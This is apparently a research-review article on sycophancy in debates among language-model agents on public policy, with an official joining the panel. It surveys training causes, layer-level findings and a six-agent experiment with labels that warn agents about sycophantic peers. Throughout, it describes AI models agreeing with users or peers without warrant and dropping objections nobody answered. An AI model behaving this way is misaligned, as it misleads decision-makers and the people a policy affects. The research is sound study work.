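# Sycophancy in debates between language-model agents and a human participant on public policy

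## Debates among language-model agents, and the person who joins them

In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Researchers first used this method to improve answers to maths and general-knowledge questions. More recently they have applied it to public policy, with models playing the parties that a policy would affect and, in some systems, a human arguing alongside them. Sycophancy in such a debate means that a model agrees with someone just because that person holds a view, when neither evidence nor argument warrants agreement.

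A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model with a role, called its persona, a set of instructions and a turn in the discussion. Some personas are short biographies. A prompt in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) casts the model as a South Korean citizen with a specified age, sex, region, education, occupation, household and background story. Other personas consist mainly of commitments. *OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy-debate system, OmouAI, whose personas each have three to five values, a list of the kinds of evidence they accept and a degree of caution in reasoning from it. These personas can be stakeholders, domain experts or devil's advocates, who only attack. An agent's stance is the position for or against a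 claim expressed in its text, and one model can play both a shopkeeper and a cyclist in the same debate.

### How a debate runs

The usual form of the method comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its worked example asks for the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The program first asks two agents separately, so neither sees the other's answer. One makes an algebra mistake and answers 225. The other works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. The program then copies each answer into the other agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. The first agent corrects its count of rubies but not of emeralds and answers 560, while the second stays at 595. After one more exchange, both answer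 595.

In each round, an agent's prompt generally contains the question, the agent's own previous answer and the previous answers of all the others. After the last round, the debate needs a single final answer. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, distinguish decentralised debates, in which the agents are equals and usually decide by majority vote, from centralised ones, in which an additional agent acts as judge.

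Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, with the version of ChatGPT then available. On arithmetic, one agent alone got 67% right and the debating group 82%. Three agents that voted without reading one another's answers got only 69%, so the gain seemed to come from the exchange. Later results are less favorable. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran the same procedure with three small models in ten different groupings. On common-sense questions, the majority vote was less accurate after the debate than before it in all ten groupings, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points, though the smallest drops are within the noise.

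Du and colleagues had already noticed that their agents were "agreeable", and that prompts which made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. They suspected that the models' training made them agreeable. Preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) point out in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that raters tend to give higher scores to answers that affirm them. The training therefore rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

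All of these accuracy scores depend on a set of agreed correct answers, and there is no agreed answer to whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre.

### Where the person stands

A person can set the claim to be debated. An official types in a proposal, perhaps chooses the agents' personas, and leaves the agents to debate it. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a system whose default mode takes a policy scenario and returns a report on the debate. The official's opinion can still reach the agents through her wording. If she asks them to debate "how the charge will rescue our city centre", every agent sees her view before any of them has answered.

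She can also take turns arguing as a participant. The agents answer her directly, and her messages join the transcript they work from in later turns. Arguing may draw more agreement than asking does. In the tests of *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models were sycophantic two to three times as often when a user pressed one side with escalating arguments as when a user asked directly for their opinion. Under that pressure, sycophancy became the most common classification for 11 of 13 models. However, the user in those tests was another language model, and it talked to a single assistant rather than a panel.

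The person can also judge the debate instead of arguing in it. This older idea of debate dates from a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems, in which models argue against each other so that a judge can assess an answer she could not have produced or checked unaided. Unless she keeps quiet until the end, she may reveal her leaning and give the agents an opinion to drift towards, even if she never makes an argument.

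Many systems let one person do more than one of these things. In OmouAI, the same user enters the policy claim, picks the personas and then argues with them.

### What the model receives

At each turn, a model receives all of this as text in a prompt, which is a sequence of messages labeled by role. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists the common roles: system for instructions and the persona, user for outside input, assistant for the model's earlier output, and tool for the results of tools such as search.

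The user label has special standing because it marks what the model's customer says. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" for resolving conflicting instructions. OpenAI's own platform rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then those of the user. But the label also covers text that no user wrote. The 2024 version of the rules described the role as holding what end users type, and also as "a catch-all" for any data that the company wants the model to have. Debate programs use the label in this broader way. In Du and colleagues' example, the other agents' answers arrive as user input.

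Whether a human participant is the user depends on how the developer assembles the prompt. The program may send her words without a label, as the user's message, or quote them in a transcript under a heading such as "transport official", between the shopkeeper and the cyclist. In the transcript, the model has one more speaker's view to weigh.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions that four recent models had answered correctly, added a false claim to each, and varied who made it. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from a source that looked authoritative, such as an expert or a lookup tool. *BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy with a similar contrast, attributing a prediction first to an unnamed outsider and then to "I" and measuring the shift in the model's stated belief. Neither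 test involves a debate, but models may well treat an official who joins a panel under her own title as both the user and an authority.

### Why an agent's stance might change

In an invented example, a city is considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. One agent plays a shopkeeper and opposes the charge because its customers come by car. A city official joins the debate and says that she favours the charge. In its next turn, the shopkeeper agent supports the charge.

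Suppose she had brought a survey of the street in which most customers arrived by bus or on foot. The shopkeeper agent's change of stance would then be a warranted revision, meaning one made because of a good argument or new evidence. Shapira and colleagues judge whether a revision is warranted by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. The agent's revision therefore stays warranted even if the survey later proves faulty, and a baseless assertion does not warrant a revision even if it happens to be true. This standard suits policy, where the results of a decision may come years later or never.

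Suppose instead that she had said only that she favours the charge and is sure it will work. The change would then be sycophancy. The test that Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) give in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* requires three things. The user has given a cue, such as a belief or a leading question; the response has shifted towards it; and the shift has weakened what they call epistemic integrity, for instance because the model stopped examining a premise or left out a relevant alternative. The test does not require a factual error, so the change can be sycophantic even though supporting a congestion charge is a respectable position. The fault is that the objection about customers disappeared without anybody answering it.

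If the official runs the traffic department, her prediction that traffic will fall is some evidence, and an agent could reasonably give it some weight. Her opinion counts for much less on whether cleaner air justifies the shopkeeper's losses.

Researchers also measure sycophancy in different ways, so a rate from one test is weak evidence of the rate on another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several forms, including agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a personal quarrel, and supporting the user's existing political views. *Pander Score* (2026) covers only factual claims and counts support that follows the user's apparent stance, beyond what any new evidence from the user accounts for.

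The official's remark may also have had no effect at all. The shopkeeper agent changed its stance only after the cyclist, the bus passenger and the economist had all come out in favour, so it may have been showing conformity, which means adopting the answer of a majority of peers under group pressure. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, regard conformity as sycophancy scaled up. Across 15 models, those that yielded more often to one authoritative user on factual questions also tended to yield more often to three agreeing agents. Yao and colleagues also use the word sycophancy for excessive agreement between agents, and warn that it leads to premature consensus, in which agents agree before anyone has examined the disagreement. Deference to a person and conformity among agents could occur in the same panel. The official might win over two agents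 merely by being the official, and the rest might then agree because of the number already in favour.

An agent can change its answer without being influenced by the others. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer multiple-choice questions, then asked each copy to reconsider its answers to the questions on which the five disagreed. The copies changed 37% of these answers without seeing the others' answers. Of the answers they kept, 29% changed to another agent's answer when the copy was shown the others' choices without any reasons. Counting every change as conformity would therefore have greatly overstated it.

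A friendly reply also does not prove a change of stance. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates among agents on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. With no instruction about tone, the agents reported strong agreement with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered, depending on the mix of models. Yet in more than 90% of comparisons, an agent ended with the option it had chosen before the debate. Agreeing with another agent's message requires no change of stance when the two already share a conclusion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* measures stance separately from speech by giving each simulated citizen a private survey before the debate and after every round.

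One can tell the cases apart by rerunning the debate with something changed. The rerun can remove only the official's opinion, only her survey, or the official herself while keeping the majority. The most direct check is a counterfactual test, which repeats the debate with her opinion reversed. If the shopkeeper agent agrees with her whichever side she takes, the evidence did not determine its position.

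### Why policy raises the stakes

A congestion charge applies to people who took no part in deciding it, such as a plumber who has to drive a van into the centre every morning. Vasileiou and colleagues observe that the parties to such a question hold different values and weigh the same evidence differently. A bad decision is also hard to spot, because there is no agreed answer to check it against, and it may be slow to undo.

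A single model's answer tends to fold conflicting views into one recommendation, and an official who reads it cannot tell whose objection was dropped. This is a reason to use several agents. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues designed KITA AI around needs that United Nations stakeholders had expressed, and they gave each agent a demographic identity and an explicit ethical outlook. If the agents still disagree at the end, the system reports the disagreement and the reasons behind each position instead of settling it by vote. The choice of personas matters a great deal, because later steps cannot recover a viewpoint that was missing from the start. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues add that the output is not a consultation with the population, because the personas carry the biases of the underlying models. A panel can cheaply supply objections before the public hearing.

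When an official debates public policy with language-model agents, the agents may drift towards her view, so that the debate repeats her opinion instead of testing it. Vasileiou and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that agent debates that include humans and take place in high-stakes settings are "beset with issues such as sycophancy and a lack of faithful explanations", meaning explanations that give the real grounds for an output. They give these problems as the reason for building OmouAI but do not measure them. The study they cite for sycophancy found that agreeable models misled novices in problem-solving tasks, a different setting from a panel arguing with an official about a road charge.

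## Why a model agrees with the person it is talking to

Researchers have traced sycophancy to two stages of a language model's training. Many attribute it to preference training, in which raters reward agreement and the model learns to agree. Others have found it in models that had no preference training, and conclude that it comes from the text the model first learned to continue. The two explanations lead to different predictions about how a panel of agents will treat an official who joins it.

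### From a rater's choice to an agreeable model

A developer builds an assistant in stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations in which an assistant answers requests. In preference training, raters compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so its answers score higher.

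Suppose a user writes that congestion charges always ruin shops and asks for comments. One answer agrees and elaborates, and another points out that shops can also gain from quieter streets. If raters pick the agreeable answer slightly more often, the reward model scores agreement slightly higher. Over many thousands of prompts, reinforcement learning makes the assistant more likely to agree, although nobody intended this.

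In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's crowd-workers had compared. The labels covered 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model used them to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points.

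Next they tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant of that year, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive defence of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the defence, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers favoured the false answers by using the best of 4,096 attempts for each, so the results show how well very persuasive flattery can score, which is better than an ordinary assistant would do.

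The results for reinforcement learning were mixed. During it, Claude 2 increasingly praised arguments the user claimed to like and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of several answers from an earlier Claude, the chosen answers repeated the mistake less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

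"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) found that all five assistants it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic in ordinary use. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user simply doubted its answer. The finding closest to a policy debate is that the assistants rated the same argument higher or lower depending on whether the user liked it. Newer models have since replaced all five.

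### How much raters reward agreement

More recent work suggests that raters are less to blame than this history implies. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons, including the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

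The gap was often largest where the user was right, and agreeing with a correct user is not a fault. But it also appeared on other claims. On moral and interpersonal claims that were wrong, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. On those with substantial disagreement on both sides, it was 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena, 14.7 in the Anthropic data and 3.3 in Community Alignment. A claim that a road charge treats shopkeepers unfairly would probably be one of these contested claims, so the overall averages may understate the pull towards agreement on policy questions, by an amount that depends on whose judgements the developer collects.

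Some developers also let a language model do the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking schemes for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on these schemes agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the scheme rewarded the opposite value. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they were likely to cause problems. When they tested 20 random values, some raised the rate and others lowered it. AI raters may therefore cause sycophancy, but the experiment cannot show how much of it they cause in commercial models.

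### Agreement in models that nobody has rated

Early evidence counts against explaining sycophancy by preference training alone. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) tested models with prompts in which users introduced themselves with their views on politics or philosophy and then asked a multiple-choice question. Larger models matched the user's view more often, and the pattern also appeared in pretrained models. The result for pretrained models is shaky, since *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a later attempt did not reproduce it on OpenAI's base models. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that larger versions of Google's PaLM repeated the user's opinion more, as did versions with instruction tuning, which relies on example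 answers rather than raters' choices.

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) directly compared base models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen) with their instruction-tuned versions, which had also gone through preference training. They kept only questions on history, government and philosophy that a model answered correctly and with high confidence on its own. They then added answers from three other models, all arguing for the same wrong option, and a closing line stating that the three agreed.

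Across four model families and three ways of presenting the panel, the base models gave way at least as often as the instruction-tuned ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the panel's answers appeared under the models' names, base Gemma gave way on 56.5% of its questions and instruction-tuned Gemma on 15.2%, though the two question sets differed somewhat. When the answers appeared as the model's own earlier messages, Qwen's rate fell from 92% in the base version to 38% after tuning. In these cases, instruction tuning seems to have made the model more resistant.

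The result makes sense because a base model has learned to predict the next word. In most writing, when three sources give the same answer, the passage ends with that answer, so the model will tend to repeat it without any wish to please anyone.

Kumarappan and Mujoo tested how often different kinds of pressure made one instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B, give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise answer correctly. A lone user who insisted aggressively on the wrong answer flipped 44% of the answers. Quoting three named models in the user's message flipped 76%, and presenting the same arguments as the model's own earlier messages or as a tool's output flipped 98%. Three unnamed and badly argued opinions, with no closing line, flipped only 10%.

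These rates also don't exactly measure wrong answers, because the researchers counted a flip when the model's internal state, about three-quarters of the way through its processing, was closer to the pattern for the wrong option than to the pattern for the right one. Their prompts ended mid-sentence, so that the next character had to be the letter of an answer. Without that ending, and with the measure recalibrated, the flip rate with a unanimous panel of four was 68% instead of 80%.

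The larger gap is that they tested the base models only against panels, never against one user's opinion, so their comparison is better evidence of agents yielding to one another than of agents yielding to a person. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They asked seven models of about seven billion parameters questions after a user had said "I believe the right answer is", followed by a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, and every model did so at least 46.6% of the time. Three of the seven, OPT, Falcon and Pythia, are plain pretrained models. These rates include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often the user's opinion overrode the model's knowledge.

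### What changes inside the model

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and the state after the last layer determines the next word. Activation patching is a way to find where in the stack an outside influence changes the answer. The researcher runs a question without pressure to agree and saves the internal state at one layer. She then runs it with the pressure, replaces the state at that layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. If this restores the right answer, the pressure had already caused the error by that layer.

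Kumarappan and Mujoo illustrate the method with a question about what Kant thought good without qualification. Llama answers "a good will" on its own and "right action" after the panel has argued for it. Across 400 questions, overwriting the state at layers 10 to 12 of Llama's 32 layers changed nothing, presumably because later layers could still take in the panel's answers from the prompt. Overwriting began to restore the right answers at layer 14, and from layer 18 onwards it recovered about 97% of the lost confidence in them. The panel's pressure therefore changes the answer between layers 14 and 18. The same range of layers was responsible in Mistral's 7B model.

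The panel's answers seem mainly to have suppressed patterns that are normally active when the model works on such questions. The researchers found little sign of a separate mechanism for agreeing. When they restored the suppressed patterns and removed the new ones, the probability of the wrong answer fell by about 22 points. But the probability of the right answer rose by only 3.5 points, so these changes explain at most part of the effect.

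Wang and colleagues studied the effect of a single user's opinion and found a similar pattern slightly later in the network. They read off which answer the model would give if it stopped after each layer. Llama's readings with and without the user's opinion were alike in the early layers and diverged around layers 16 to 19. The right answer then pulled ahead if the user had given no opinion. Otherwise, the user's option took over without the right answer ever building a lead.

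In an activation patching test, replacing Llama's state at layer 32 with the state from the unpressured run cut its agreement by 36%. Layer 32 is the model's last, so replacing the state there is close to replacing the answer. The layer-by-layer readings are better evidence of where the opinion takes effect.

A user's opinion and a panel's consensus may influence a model through the same internal mechanism. Zhang and Chen compared the internal changes each causes and argue that both move the model's state in a common direction. Across their 15 models, though, the tendency to yield to one user accounted for only about 31% of the variation in yielding to three agents. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that a lone user's claim about a calculation took effect in the same layers as a panel's, but that on history and philosophy it took effect in much later layers.

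### How both explanations can hold

Preference training selects among the answers that a model can already produce. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal condition: training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward answers. The effect therefore depends on both the base model's tendencies and the raters' preferences. With raters like those in Community Alignment, who barely favored agreement, the same training could leave a model no more sycophantic than before, or less so, which would fit the results for Gemma and Qwen.

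Yang (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three benchmarks at every major training stage. Sycophancy was typically well established by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so preference training was probably not its main cause. The effect may not come entirely from pretraining, because the example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning may also teach deference.

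Different kinds of agreement may also have different causes. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that separated deferring to an opinion already in the prompt from giving up a correct answer when the user merely challenges it. Giving up a correct answer was largely absent from the base models in which the study could measure it, but present after later training. A base model may echo an opinion because echoing is common in text, while models seem to learn to back down at "Are you sure?" when they are trained as assistants.

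### How sycophantic recent models are

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that, according to Wang and colleagues, had drawn wide criticism for echoing users uncritically. Models released since then vary widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4, by sending each one 3,298 single messages from invented users. Every message combined a false, disputed or unverifiable claim with pressure to agree, such as flattery or an appeal to status. A language model judged whether each answer failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. Its judgments matched people's about 92% of the time on the samples that people also labelled.

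The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% in the least sycophantic model to 47.88% in the most, with the Claude models near the low end. The researchers wrote the messages to provoke agreement, so the rates don't describe everyday use. But all 14 models faced the same messages, so their rates can be compared, and the choice of model may matter more to a debate than most features of the debate's design. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer flagship models.

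Averaged over the models, the rate was also higher when the user showed little openness to disagreement (34.2%) than when the user seemed to welcome it (14.0%). A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. A profile of somebody else made little difference. If an official's assistant keeps notes on her role and opinions, and the program passes those notes to the agents, the agents may therefore agree with her more than with a stranger who types the same words.

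A model that avoids false claims may still shift its position on contested ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises earlier work in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. This counterfactual test with a single user is probably the closest of these measurements to the case of an official arguing for a road charge.

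### What to expect when an official joins the panel

If preference training is the main cause, the agents should defer to the user in particular, because training rewarded responses that users approved of. The official's remarks would then influence the agents more than the same remarks from the cyclist agent. Quoting her in the transcript as one more speaker should weaken the effect, and a model trained on better-chosen comparisons should defer to her less.

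Wang and colleagues' comparison of wording seems to support this. Models sided with a wrong opinion 13.6% more often when it began "I believe" than when the prompt attributed it to a third person. But the difference appeared in all seven models, including the three that were only pretrained, so preference training cannot be its only source. In the same tests, claiming to be an expert barely increased agreement, which conflicts with other work on how models treat labelled sources.

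If the tendency comes from pretraining, any confident statement in the prompt should sway an agent, whoever made it, and repetition should strengthen the effect. The official would then persuade agents mostly through other agents, since each one that adopts her view repeats it to the rest. Kumarappan and Mujoo's panels suggest this could happen abruptly. When a user's message quoted four other models, Llama accepted the wrong answer on about 13% of questions if three of them backed it and on 80% if all four did. When the models' answers appeared as Llama's own earlier messages, three wrong answers out of four were enough to change its answer on 60% of questions. A debate program that mistakenly copies the transcript into an agent's own earlier messages could make that agent much easier to sway without anyone noticing.

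One dissenting agent may prevent this. When the user's message quoted three other models that all gave wrong answers, replacing one of those answers with a well-argued right one cut the rate from 76% to 5%. Stating the right answer without reasons achieved most of the same reduction. This protection is useful, but it suggests that the model was responding mainly to the disagreement and only a little to the argument, which is what should decide a policy debate.

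The two explanations can also apply to different moments of the same debate. If an official states her view in the opening message, the shopkeeper agent may agree because of a tendency that base models already show. If she waits until the agent has made its case and then asks whether it is sure, it may back down because of a tendency that seems to come with assistant training. Keeping her opinion out of the opening message would help with the first problem but not the second.

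Most of this evidence comes from questions with one correct answer, which gives the model a basis for resisting pressure. Zhang and Chen describe a model's confidence as a barrier to social pressure, though strong pressure can still overcome it. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that a lone user's insistence flipped 44% of answers in history and philosophy, but 65.5% in subjects that need calculation, where the model has to work out the answer instead of recalling it. A model also cannot simply recall whether cleaner air justifies a shopkeeper's losses, so an agent may give way to the official more easily on that question than on any in these tests.

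## Six agents and a user who is wrong

The experiments so far put a model in front of either one person or a group of agents. When an official joins a panel of agents, each agent faces both pressures, because it reads her opinion and then the other agents' verdicts on it. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the closest published test of this arrangement. Six agents received a multiple-choice question with a user's wrong answer to it, and decided over several rounds whether the user was right. The questions were not about policy, and the user was only a line of text in the prompt, not a real person.

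### What the agents read

The questions came from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Kasprova and colleagues took 50 questions from each of five subjects: professional law, business ethics, elementary mathematics, machine learning and high-school biology. For each question they picked one of the three wrong options at random and had the user endorse it. The agents ran on six open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four were Qwen models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion.

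In the first round, each agent's prompt opened with "I am the user", gave the question and the user's stance, and asked whether that stance was factually correct. The agent had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". In each later round, the prompt repeated this and added one line per peer with that peer's verdict, such as "llama8b: incorrect". It also stated that the goal was to find the factually correct answer and that the agent could keep or change its verdict. Agents did not see the reasons for their peers' verdicts or their own earlier verdicts. Four such rounds followed the first, or five according to one passage of the paper, and the majority verdict at the end counted as the group's answer.

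Suppose the right answer to a law question is B and the user endorses C. In the first round, Llama 3B and Qwen 14B answer "correct" and the other four agents answer "incorrect". Qwen 7B then rereads the user's claim along with the other agents' verdicts, two for the user and three against, and must answer again. If it switches to "correct", the group is split three to three.

### Three ways to count giving way

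The researchers first asked each model every question neutrally, without the user, and recorded which option it chose. They then measured sycophancy in three ways. Let N be the number of questions, and K the number on which the model's own choice differs from the user's.

- Agreement rate = (questions on which the model endorses the user) / N
- Stance-change sycophancy = (questions among the K on which it endorses the user) / K
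- Confident sycophancy = (sum, over the K questions, of the probability the model gives to "correct") / K

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and differs from the user on 90. It endorses the user's answer on 18 of those 90 and on 6 of the other 10. Its agreement rate is 24/100, or 0.24, and its stance-change sycophancy is 18/90, or 0.20. If, on the 90 questions, it gave "correct" a probability of 0.9 when it endorsed the user's answer and 0.1 when it didn't, its confident sycophancy would be (18 × 0.9 + 72 × 0.1)/90, or 0.26.

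The agreement rate mixes sycophancy with error. The model had picked the user's wrong option by itself on 10 questions, so agreeing with the user on those required no deference. Stance-change sycophancy excludes them, but the remaining 90 include some on which the model had chosen a different wrong option and some on which it was guessing. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) limits the denominator to questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options swap places. If that left 60 of the 90 questions, and the model switched to the user's answer on 6 of them, its rate would fall from 0.20 to 0.10.

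Whether a model is guessing can greatly affect how often it gives in to peers, according to an experiment by Hussain and Nielbo (2026) in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They told 23 open-weight models that four peers all agreed on a wrong answer. On MMLU, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers for the peers' wrong one. The rate was 14.7% for answers the models had already kept against one wrong peer and 73.4% for the rest.

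A second problem is that the neutral prompt asks a model to choose among four options, while the user's prompt asks it to judge one. A model might choose B and still accept C when asked only about C, even without a user. Kasprova and colleagues ran no condition that asks about C without a user, so their measures cannot separate the user's influence from the effect of changing the question. *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with that study, makes a similar comparison by presenting the same content either as a statement to verify or as something a speaker had said. Its score for the shift in verdicts averaged 15.9 percentage points across five models, and the shift went towards agreement in some subjects and towards disagreement in others.

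### What happened over the rounds

When the agents had only their peers' verdicts to go on, they became less accurate as the discussion continued. Kasprova and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies sycophancy because agents that side with the user lead others to do the same. That is plausible, but there are other possible causes. Wynn and colleagues found that small models can lose accuracy in debates even when no user has stated an opinion. Models also change some answers merely because someone asks them again. In addition, the prompt repeats the user's claim every round. Running the same discussion without the user's opinion would show how much of the decline that opinion caused.

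As a possible remedy, the researchers then told each agent how sycophantic its peers were, using scores from 250 separate questions. The base score is a model's sycophancy when it answers alone. The discussion-based score uses the model's final verdicts in practice discussions. The dynamic score starts from the base score and adds 0.2 each time a model that had privately disagreed with the user switches to the user's side, so a model with a base score of 0.20 that switched twice on a question would end at 0.60. Because language models handle raw numbers poorly, the program sorted the six models by score and assigned each model one of four labels, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic".

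With these labels, accuracy rose over the rounds and then leveled off. The base score worked best, although it required the least computation. It raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 points over the discussion without labels. Llama 3B gained the most, 22 points. Qwen 7B was the only model with no statistically significant gain under any condition.

The 10.5-point gain is less certain than it looks because the 750 test instances are not independent. They consist of 250 questions, each used three times, once for each measure of sycophancy. If accuracy was near 75%, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 4 points with 750 independent questions and about 8 with 250. Even with the wider margin, the gain is real, though it could be small.

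On their poster for the conference SIGDIAL 2026, Kasprova and colleagues also report that sycophancy after the discussion fell by 8.8 points for the group and by 21.6 for Llama 3B. This mostly repeats their accuracy result. Since the user is always wrong, a verdict is accurate exactly when it rejects the user's claim, so accuracy equals one minus the agreement rate. Llama 3B's gain of 22.0 points in accuracy therefore almost matches its loss of 21.6 in sycophancy. The researchers take the match as a sign that reducing sycophancy makes models more correct, but it follows almost entirely from the user always being wrong.

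### Whose verdicts the agents followed

If the labels work as intended, agents should discount the peers that side with the user too readily and follow the ones that don't. To check this, Kasprova and colleagues measured each peer's influence. Whenever an agent switched its verdict, they credited every peer that had held the new verdict in the previous round. If all five peers had equal influence, each would receive 20% of the credit.

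Without labels, Llama 3B had the largest share, at 23% to 27% of the influence on each other agent. The researchers report that the labels moved influence towards the more reliable Qwen models. Their figures for the base score bear this out only in part:

| Source of influence | Average share without labels | Average share with base-score labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 25.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama 8B | 20.4% | 15.4% |
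| Qwen 3B | 17.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 18.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 17.6% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 19.6% | 20.0% |

(The averages are simple means over the five agents that each model could influence.)

Both Llama models lost influence, while Qwen 3B, one of the two smallest models, gained the most. Qwen 32B, which almost never endorsed a wrong user when it answered alone, gained almost none. Qwen 14B had endorsed wrong users more often than any other model, including on half the machine learning questions, so it probably had one of the worse labels, but its influence still rose slightly.

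Influence in this sense also shows only that an agent switched to an answer after a peer gave it. If an agent switches to "incorrect" after four peers said "incorrect", all four are credited, even if it heeded only some of them or none. The clearer effect of the labels is that agents switched less often overall, and most switched towards the user fewer times.

### What the labels themselves contributed

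An agent might become more accurate because it learns which peers to trust, or because any warning about sycophancy makes it warier of the user. The prompt with the labels contains such a warning. It describes a more sycophantic agent as one that was more likely in past cases to "validate the user's incorrect stance", and a less sycophantic one as having resisted an incorrect user. An agent could infer that users in these discussions tend to be wrong, and here they always were.

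Kasprova and colleagues' controls include two in which the program assigned the labels at random, either in four grades or in two halves ("sycophantic" and "not sycophantic"), with similar wording around them. If the benefit came only from the warning, random labels should have helped as much as real ones. Random labels did reduce sycophancy, but generally less than the real rankings did, so the ranking seems to add something. The random labels had a mixed effect on accuracy, with some models getting worse in some subjects. The 10.5-point gain is measured against a discussion with no labels, so the part that comes from knowing which peers are sycophantic must be smaller.

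Another control ranked the models by accuracy instead of sycophancy. It also gave mixed results, which suggests that the sycophancy ranking doesn't just reflect general ability.

The choice of subjects could also have made the remedy look better than it is. The researchers picked four of the five because models gave way there often or unevenly, and kept biology, where sycophancy was low, as a check. Across all 57 subjects, stance-change sycophancy was zero for most pairs of model and subject. They therefore repeated the discussions on 15 other subjects, including philosophy, moral scenarios and world religions, with 15 questions in each and the scores they had already computed. Accuracy rose by 14 points, so the gain does not depend on the original five subjects. However, this rerun left out the random labels, and if the users are still all wrong, a warning about wrong users would be just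 as useful in the new subjects as in the old ones.

### A user who is never right

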